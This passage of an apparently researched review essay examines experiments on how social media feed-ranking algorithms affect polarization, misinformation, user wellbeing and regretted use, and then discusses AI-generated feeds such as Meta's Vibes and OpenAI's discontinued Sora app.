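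The control group had Facebook's normal feed for only part of the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate their effect. Between early November 2020 and early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets dropped by around 24%.

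This weakens the finding that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The emergency changes probably caused part of that difference, but are unlikely to have caused all of it. Even if they had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal ranked feed would still have had about 22% less than the chronological one (1 − 0.591/0.76 ≈ 0.22). The changes were in place for only a little over half of the experiment, so the true correction may be smaller. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different definitions of untrustworthy content, and a surge of election rumors could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

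Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers could not have known that the system changed partway through the study. The null result on attitudes still holds for the comparison the researchers made, between a chronological feed and an unusually cautious ranked one. It is weaker evidence about the feed people normally see.

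Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Meta has never published the exact timing and effects of most of the changes. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate its independence, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did not need X's cooperation, because users could already choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks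 in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The study was in effect two experiments, turning the algorithm on for people who had been without it and off for people who were used to it.

| Outcome at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
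|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on changed all four outcomes. The priority people gave to Republican issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points. This measure appears to be the share of each person's top three issues that Republicans consider important. If so, the increase equals about one person in seven replacing one of their three issues with a Republican one. Opposition to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump rose by 5.5 points, and unfavorable views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4.

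An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Partisanship and affective polarization did not change.

These estimates are imprecise because only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the groups were too small to test this reliably.

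Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index of political attitudes changed by 0.017 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant and not in the liberal direction. This part of the experiment had 3,759 participants, three times as many as the other part, so it would very probably have detected a liberal shift of 0.12 standard deviations.

The table also shows that after seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave answers close to those of people who had been using it all along. The algorithm may have shifted the long-term users' views in the same way earlier, with its effect levelling off within weeks. But the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, and those who chose the chronological feed were more likely to have a college degree, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

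### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off did little because people keep following the accounts they discovered through it. To test this, they asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The ranked feed had more conservative posts than the unranked one (17.1% against 14.6%) and slightly more liberal ones (33.0% against 32.0%). It also had more posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and fewer from news organizations (11.3% against 26.7%).

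People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists but not liberal ones. As a result, at the end of the experiment, posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who discovers an activist through the algorithm and follows the account will still see the activist's posts after turning the algorithm off. Consistent with this, people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one followed much the same kinds of accounts as people who kept the ranked feed.

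The evidence that people followed new accounts is good, but it is less clear that following them changed people's opinions. The researchers randomized which feed people saw but not which accounts they followed, so some people may have followed conservative activists because their views had already shifted. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end.

The asymmetry could also come from differences between the people in each group. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to it. A better test would turn the algorithm on for chronological users and then off again, to see whether the same people keep their new opinions.

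### Reranking hostile posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change matters. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed participants' exposure to only one kind of post. A language model checked political posts on X for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of the eight signs counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the change.

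The experiment, later published in Science, had 1,256 participants in the summer of 2024 and lasted ten days. Feeds were unchanged for the first three days. A browser extension then moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, and added hostile posts from the participant's own political side to the feeds of others. Each of these two groups had its own control group.

| Change | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party afterwards (95% interval) |
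|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Hostile posts added | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Either result would be weak alone because both intervals nearly include zero, but they are more convincing together because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects of similar size. In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and less sad. The emotional effects were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment, and nobody measured whether the warmth toward the other party lasted.

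A larger and longer experiment found a smaller effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives, most of which added constructive posts of some kind or ranked them higher. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees, partly because people rated their own party lower, and reduced the preregistered polarization index by 0.027 standard deviations.

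Two of the alternatives had significant effects individually. One ranked compassionate or curious posts higher and insults and outrage lower, and the other added articles from credible news sources. A version of the first that only ranked compassionate or curious posts higher had no significant effect, although the difference between the two versions was too small to rule out chance.

Polarization was one of ten preregistered outcomes, and the effect was only just significant, so it could be due to chance. Still, the estimated effects of all five alternative feeds were in the same direction, and their average is close to the effect Piccardi and colleagues found. The new feeds did not change support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

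### How the null and positive results fit together

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different changes. Neither Meta's experiment nor Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X found a change in attitudes when the algorithm was turned off. The main evidence of an effect comes from turning an algorithm on for people who had not been using one, which the Meta studies did not test. By 2020, it would have been hard to find many active Facebook users who had never had a ranked feed.

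The studies also looked for different kinds of change. Guess and colleagues measured polarization and other attitudes, while Gauthier and colleagues found a shift to the right on X. A measure of polarization would not detect such a shift if everyone moved equally far, because the distance between the parties would stay the same. On X, only Republicans and independents seem to have moved, which should widen the gap on issues somewhat. But feelings about the parties are probably harder to change than opinions about a recent news story, and neither team detected a change in those feelings.

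On Facebook, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one lowered incivility but raised the amount of political and untrustworthy content, and these effects may have offset each other. A feed designed to reduce hostility can do so without changing most other content. Piccardi and colleagues did this by moving hostile posts so far down the feed that people saw very few of them.

Politics is also much more prominent on X than on Facebook. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X were political, whereas posts linking to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. The Facebook figure leaves out political posts without links, but the difference is large enough that the same percentage change in political content would involve many more posts on X.

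An experiment's timing also matters. During a presidential campaign, people hear about politics from many sources and may already have made up their minds, so a change to one feed has less room to influence them. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment more than a year before an election. Even so, both reranking experiments found effects during the 2024 campaign.

Finally, some effects are too small for a given study to detect. Piccardi and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect changes of 2 to 2.5 degrees, so they could easily have missed the 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues found. Studies lasting weeks or months also cannot measure the effects of years of use. Leaving a platform is a stronger treatment than changing its feed, and in one experiment, deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization. When people deactivated Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election,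 their reported votes shifted slightly away from Trump, but the shift did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

### Small effects and large electorates

An effect of about five percentage points is small for an individual. If 100 people switched to X's algorithm, five or six more of them would call the Trump investigations unacceptable, and the rest would answer as before.

The effect on an electorate depends on how many people a platform reaches and whether changed opinions lead to changed votes. Suppose a platform reaches 20% of voters and changes the opinion of 5% of them on some issue, all in the same direction. These people make up 1% of the electorate. If one in ten of them also switches from one candidate to the other, 0.1% of votes switch and the margin moves by 0.2 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election. The one-in-ten figure is a guess,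 and it may be too high, since Gauthier and colleagues found that partisanship did not change.

Most of any such effect may also have happened already. Three-quarters of the participants were using X's ranked feed before the experiment began, so turning it on for everyone else would affect only a minority. New users start with the algorithm on, so it could keep influencing people as they join, but its effect on each person would not grow by another five points every seven weeks.

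Changes in hostility may be easier to produce on a large scale. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap in how Americans feel about the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a narrowing of 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of growth. They argue that the effect would be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because the extension did not work on phones and because creators would have a reason to post less hostile material. Both arguments are plausible but untested. The comparison with the national trend may overstate the importance of the change, since the average participant would hardly notice a difference of 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

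### Engagement or the owner's choices

X's algorithm could favor conservative posts because they get more engagement or because the company prefers them. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, since it compared the whole ranking system with no ranking. Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment ran, but he did not endorse Trump until a year later.

Some of the evidence suggests that the algorithm favored posts that drew engagement. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, and the algorithm promoted activists on the left as well as the right. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform.

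An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, shows that engagement ranking can promote divisive posts even when the people running it don't intend it to. William Brady and colleagues tested feeds there in the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Their engagement-based ranking amplified toxic, emotional and moralizing political content, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). A more diverse feed reduced this amplification without making people enjoy the platform less. According to notes on the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the researchers detected no change in how extreme people's views on issues were. Engagement ranking therefore seems able to make a feed more toxic fairly quickly without necessarily making its users more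 extreme.

Platform owners can override engagement-based ranking. In 2020, Facebook made emergency changes that reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news within weeks. It later withdrew them, and some employees said it did so to protect growth. When Stray and colleagues replaced the rankings on three platforms with their own alternatives, average time spent per day rose by 0.32 minutes on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. These changes are small enough that an owner might be able to make a feed calmer, or more partisan, without greatly reducing the time people spend on it.

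## Whether engagement matches what users want for themselves

Platforms usually treat engagement as a sign that people like what they see, and some evidence supports this. When Stray and colleagues replaced the rankings on three platforms with more constructive ones, participants reported slightly worse experiences. But many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like. Whether extra engagement helps or harms users depends on which evidence deserves more weight.

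### What people do, say and approve of

Revealed preference is what people choose, such as the videos they watch. Stated preference is what they say they want, for example in a survey. Endorsed preference is what they approve of on reflection. Companies have enormous amounts of data on what people do, much less on what they say they want, and almost none on what they would endorse.

What people do can conflict with what they say they want, and it may not be clear which is the better guide to what they want. For example, a man might say in a survey that he wants more documentaries, then skip them and watch boxing. He may be too tired for documentaries after work, or he may have given the answer that sounded better.

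What people say they want can also differ from what they would endorse. A woman might mark every post from the opposing party as unwanted. A platform that followed each of her answers would build a feed that never shows her the other side's arguments, but she might well say no if asked whether she wants such a feed.

The hardest conflict is between what people do and what they endorse. For example, a student might open Instagram every day because her friends make plans there. She has thought about it and believes that using the app is the right decision, but she would prefer that nobody at her college used it.

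### Two selves and one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user, who sees items one at a time. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more. The impulsive self finds each item tempting with probability p, and then the user goes on to the next item whatever the reflective self wants. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could have done instead. This gives

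expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the items the user wants, and the part with p covers the extra items that follow. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected net value is negative.

Suppose each wanted item is worth 3 and each item costs 1.

| Version of the feed | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
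|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More satisfying (q = 0.875, p = 0.5) | 8 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| More tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Very tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

An A/B test would show 50% longer sessions for both the more satisfying feed and the more tempting one, though the first makes the user better off and the second makes them worse off. The very tempting feed has the longest sessions and is almost worthless to the user. If p rises a little further, to 0.92, the user stops visiting and engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

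The platform in this model tries to make its users happy and goes wrong only because it assumes that what they do shows what they prefer. A company that also wants ad revenue has a further reason to choose the tempting feed. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is close to ideal for users if no item is very tempting and all are of roughly equal value, a kind of content they compare to salad.

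The model assumes that users' reflective preferences are the ones that count, which is debatable. Someone who plans an evening of self-improvement and watches comedy instead may have made a bad plan. The model also assumes that users can accurately judge whether a visit will be worthwhile. If people underestimate how long they will stay, they may keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

### Ranking by what users say they want

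*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, later published in PNAS Nexus) compared two versions of Twitter's feed for 806 American users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

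The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the party the participant opposed, by 0.24. Participants felt angrier after reading them, and slightly happier. They wanted to see the ranked tweets only a little more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18.

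Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed increased time spent, so its political selections seem to have held people's attention even though they weren't what people said they wanted. This result concerns the recommender itself, not notifications or infinite scroll, because each person rated both sets of tweets in the same survey. Friends cannot fully explain the difference either, though earlier recommendations had probably influenced which accounts people followed.

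Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 collected. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based feed. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So the feed participants wanted was more one-sided. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility toward the other side without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

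The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets per person, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform could search millions of posts and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study could not measure whether people would have spent less time on it or been glad of it a month later.

### Self-control and habit

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that measured the gap between how much people use social media and how much they would choose in advance to use it. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that tracked their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 40% wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and about 42% wanted no change.

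To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction had lasted without payment, which suggests that using social media now makes people use it more later.

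To test for self-control problems, the researchers let other participants set daily time limits that their phones would enforce from the next day. 89% chose to set one, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

The researchers combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. The 48-minute estimate is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced, so it depends heavily on the model. Even that reduction may be larger than limits would produce under ordinary conditions, because the surveys guided people through setting them. On the other hand,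 the experiment took place before short-video feeds spread across the major platforms.

People who overuse an app may enjoy some of their time on it, regret the rest, and still be better off having it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users.

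The experiment changed total time on six kinds of apps but not how those apps ranked content. Some of the 48 minutes may come from recommendations that are hard to resist, but messages from friends, notifications and boredom could also contribute.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Quitting social media makes people feel slightly better, as we would expect if much of their use is unwanted. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. Before the 2020 election, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay away for one week.

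Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. This effect is about 22% as large as that of an average psychological intervention, such as a course of therapy or mindfulness training. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041 standard deviations, but this result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

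People who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes a day less, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes because most of the freed time went to other apps. People who left Instagram replaced all of their Instagram time with other apps. The study therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with alternatives that include TikTok and YouTube, so it cannot measure what life without recommenders would be like. Its participants were also unusual, since fewer than 1% of the people invited completed it.

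Smaller experiments have often found no effect. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a review that pooled earlier experiments and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. But a small experiment can easily miss an effect as small as Facebook's. An experiment that didn't use people's earlier answers to reduce noise would need about 8,700 participants, split evenly between two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

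*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four more recent experiments that asked young adults to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Mental health did not improve among the more than 870 participants, but most of those asked to cut back exceeded their limits. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of asking people to cut back than about the effect of actually doing so. The participants' difficulty keeping to their limits also fits the earlier finding that people have trouble following their own plans, since phone-enforced limits produced a lasting reduction in that experiment.

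### Using an app and wishing it did not exist

Deactivation studies change one person's use while everyone else's stays the same. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on what more than 1,000 American college students would want if their classmates quit too. The researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on four weeks without the app and told them their answers could lead to real payments and deactivations.

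| Accounts to be deactivated | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own, while others keep theirs | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student's own, after the researchers ask other participants to quit too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Those of all participants at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user would want to be paid to quit a platform alone but would pay to have everyone quit together. Among users who felt this way, fear of missing out was the most common main reason for staying, given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. Among people who did not use TikTok, 83% would pay to have it shut down on campus. These findings support Harris and Raskin's point that teenagers may join a platform to avoid exclusion, and they weaken the argument that people who stay must be benefiting.

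The evidence that users would rather be without the app is stronger for TikTok on one measure and for Instagram on another. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for a month-long shutdown that included their friends, compared with 46% of Instagram users. But when asked whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. Some people may want a month's break with their friends without wanting to lose TikTok for good.

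There are also doubts about who took part and what they expected. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024) reports that only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join its deactivation study. Instagram participants thought the campus-wide shutdown had about a 45% chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely wanted more strongly to get rid of the app, so doubts about the shutdown may have made the estimates too low.

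The trap depends on who else uses the app, and a different ranking need not change that. Students might still feel left out if they weren't on Instagram, even if it showed posts in chronological order. Ranking could make the problem worse by showing people the parties they missed, but the experiment did not test this.

### The dispute over adolescents

Most of the public argument is about adolescents, but there is the least experimental evidence for this group, and all the experiments above used adults. The closest result to evidence on adolescents is from the Instagram deactivation study, where women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned this comparison beforehand, so it needs to be replicated.

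A five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents, published in *Pediatrics*, found that compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls. It found no similar cycle for anxiety (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*). Following the same people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but trouble at home or school could still increase both compulsive use and depressive symptoms.

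Skeptics think any general effect of social media on mental health is negligible. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026) writes in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* that time spent on social media has "basically zero" value for predicting young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) cites two large studies against the claim that social media is destroying children's mental health.

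Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ferguson's claim is about hours of use, while the Pediatrics study measured use that people find hard to control. Two teenagers can each spend three hours a day on TikTok, one happily and the other while trying to stop. If 5% of teenagers became worse off by half a standard deviation while nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.025 standard deviations.

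Correlations can't settle the matter for either side. When the deactivation researchers applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms* (Xiao, 2026) reports that among young adults with high use and existing symptoms such as depression or anxiety, symptoms improved as use fell. However, they may have used social media less because they were feeling better. None of this research isolates the effects of ranking from those of the rest of social media.

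### Whether surveys and long-term metrics correct the problem

Platforms can reply that they already correct for regretted use. YouTube counts only watch time that viewers rate highly, or that a model predicts they would. Other companies train or test for retention, on the theory that people do not return to what they regret. Facebook did catch a mistake with a long-term metric when it found that extra notifications lowered engagement over a year.

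Survey ratings of individual videos can miss regret about a whole session. A viewer may give five stars to each of ten videos and still regret losing sleep by watching until two in the morning. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking about whole sessions and checking whether longer ones leave people more satisfied. In their model, satisfaction with the very tempting feed would rise with session length at first and then fall, so the feed would fail this check.

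However, the more tempting feed would pass, because its longer sessions are worth more on average than its shorter ones, even though switching from the original feed lowered the average value of a session from 9 to 6. A platform could detect that loss by surveying users of both feeds in an A/B test and comparing their average satisfaction, if enough people answered honestly.

Retention is a weaker safeguard. In the model, the user returns to all four feeds in the table, even the almost worthless one, because each visit still leaves the user slightly better off than not visiting. Real people probably visit less often as an app gets worse, so retention should reflect some of the decline. But a student who opens TikTok every morning still counts as a retained user, even if that student would pay to rid the campus of it.

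Allcott and colleagues propose a more useful distinction, in which a feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. A platform could test this by asking a random group of users each Sunday whether they want features such as autoplay or an endless feed for the coming week. Most large platforms already offer time limits, but few people use them, partly because the companies place them deep in settings menus.

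## Feeds of AI-generated content

A recommender can only show what somebody has made. If nobody has posted a good video in Slovenian about keeping bees on a balcony, the platform can't show one to a viewer who wants it, however well it ranks its catalogue. Models that produce text, images and video could remove this limit by letting the platform make the missing video itself. AI models would then make items as well as select them, producing a generated feed.

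On Meta's July 2026 call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that feeds already draw on posts from friends and creators, and that AI would add a "whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content".

### What an unlimited supply would add

If the appeal of videos to a given user follows a bell curve, a much larger catalogue makes the best video only modestly more appealing. The best of a million videos would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion about 6.1. A recommender that always found the best video would therefore gain only 1.2 standard deviations of appeal from a catalogue a thousand times larger, even though this adds 10 bits of selection by Yudkowsky's measure. A real recommender gains less because it picks the video with the highest predicted appeal. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with what the user likes, the gain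 falls to 0.6 standard deviations. Extra supply would matter more if appeal did not follow a bell curve and a few videos were far more appealing than the rest.

A generator can also shift the whole distribution of appeal upward, which a larger catalogue cannot do. If training on engagement raised the appeal of the average generated video by 1.2 standard deviations, the best of a million generated videos would be as appealing as the best of a billion ordinary ones. So training the generator on engagement probably matters more than the number of videos it makes. Volume matters most where there are few videos on a subject, as for the beekeeper, and less for a football fan, who already has more good videos than anyone could watch.

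Human creators also make more of what gets views, but this takes them days or weeks, and they care about their reputations and get bored with repeating themselves. A generator trained on engagement would adapt faster and without those restraints. It would also have whatever incentive a recommender has to change people's tastes, and more ways to do so.

### Four kinds of AI content in feeds

The phrase "AI feed" covers several arrangements, and some of them are much further along than others.

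| Arrangement | What determines which items exist | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary feed ranks AI-made uploads with everything else | People who post | Common on large platforms |
| A feed shows only AI clips | People who write prompts | Meta's Vibes is running; OpenAI closed Sora |
| The system makes an item for one person | That person's history and interests | Meta plans it for feeds; chatbots do it with text on request |
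| Developers train the generator on engagement | Measured responses to earlier items | In use for ads; Meta has not announced it for feed videos |

Training a generator on engagement doesn't require personalization, although these are usually thought of as steps in a sequence. A company can train on the average response of a large audience, and in advertising this came before personalization.

Despite their name, generative recommenders such as OneRec don't belong in the table because they only pick existing videos. The "Generative Recommender" that Meta introduced for ads in 2026 also predicts which existing ad suits a person.

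Measurements of how much AI content people see are rough. For its *AI Slop Report* (2025), the video software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classified 104 of the first 500 Shorts in the feed, or 21%, as AI-generated. But a new account has no viewing history, so this share may be far from what a regular user sees. Meta told investors in January 2026 that nearly 10% of the Reels people view each day came from its Edits app, but that figure doesn't measure AI content, because people also use Edits to cut together ordinary phone footage.

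### Vibes and its missing numbers

Meta launched Vibes in September 2025 as a feed inside its Meta AI app. According to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025), people can make a clip from scratch, remix one they see by adding music or changing its style, and post the result to Vibes, Instagram or Facebook. Meta promised that the feed would become more personalized over time, meaning it would get better at choosing among clips other people had prompted. Website Planet reported that the models came partly from the image-generation companies Midjourney and Black Forest Labs. It also collected the top comments under Zuckerberg's announcement, including "gang nobody want this".

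If Meta's account is accurate, the comments did not predict usage well. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that retention was "looking good so far" and that usage was growing quickly every week. Meta also reported that people were generating more than ten times as many images and videos in the Meta AI app as before the launch. TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos* reports that the company began testing a separate Vibes app in February 2026, citing "strong early traction" but declining to share specific numbers. Vibes now has its own app and website in some countries.

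None of this shows that many people watch Vibes. A tenfold increase from an unknown starting point could be large or small. It also measures what people make, while a feed depends on what they watch, and most people only watch. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* cites an old rule of thumb that 90% of users consume, 9% edit or distribute, and 1% create. Its writer, the technology analyst Ben Thompson, found Vibes "genuinely compelling" as a product for the 90%, but quickly tired of Sora's feed.

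Nobody mentioned Vibes on the July 2026 call where Zuckerberg made the prediction about infinite content. Executives leave many products out of such calls, but they rarely leave out a success that supports their main argument, so the omission may mean that Vibes was not a success.

### Sora's short life

According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), OpenAI released the Sora app the same month Meta launched Vibes and hoped to win some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that goes to short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Sora reached the top of the US App Store soon after its debut.

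Monthly downloads of the Sora app then fell 66%, from a peak of about 3.33 million in November 2025 to 1.13 million in February 2026, according to figures in ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that new downloads fell by 32% in December alone, a month when most apps do well. In-app purchases brought in roughly $2.1 million, which is less than 50 cents per download even if only the November and February downloads are counted.

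OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the app and website were to go offline on April 26 and the developer service on September 24. The company also dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT and wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney, according to *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026).

Sora is the best available evidence that the novelty of an all-AI feed wears off, but it is only one app. Its download counts show how many people tried it, but not how many kept using it. Downloads peaked in November, the month Sora came to Android phones, which would have raised them temporarily. Sora also depended on people installing a new app and building a circle of friends there, whereas AI clips inside Instagram would reach people who already open Instagram every day.

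OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app was using a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. Sora might have survived if it had been more popular or if OpenAI had had spare processors.

### Making a video for one person

In January 2026, Zuckerberg said that people would soon open Meta's apps to find an AI that understands them and can "even generate great personalized content" for them. In July, Meta introduced Muse Image, which produces pictures, and Muse Video, which produces clips with sound. Both are separate from Meta's Muse agent. Muse Image was available immediately, but Muse Video was available only as a preview. Muse Video ranked third on a public leaderboard for text-to-video models, behind models from Google and ByteDance,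 according to *余家辉交卷！Meta MSL连发图像/视频模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. So by mid-2026 Meta had a competitive video model, billions of daily users and detailed records of what they watch, but it had not announced a feed that combines the three.

Some of the technology needed to generate content for individual users already exists. Instagram users can now write in ordinary words what they want to see more or less of, and Meta could pass these instructions to a generator as easily as to a ranking model. Meta also found in early tests of its chatbot that personalized answers led to higher engagement, though it did not say by how much. Answering a question is quite different from showing someone a video they didn't request, but these tests are the closest thing to a test of whether people respond to content made for them.

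Pictures of friends are an obvious way to make generated content personal, but the friends may object, and better models won't solve that problem. When Muse Image launched, users could mention a public Instagram account in a prompt, and it would draw on that person's photos. Hall (2026), in *Meta removes feature that let users generate AI images*, reports that Meta withdrew the feature the same week, after the default setting caused controversy.

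Cost is a bigger obstacle for now. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta earned $59.4 billion from ads on apps with 3.6 billion daily users, or about 18 cents per person per day. Someone who watches ten-second clips for half an hour sees 180 of them. If Meta made every clip for that one person and spent all its ad revenue on it, it could afford

18 cents ÷ 180 clips = 0.1 cents per clip

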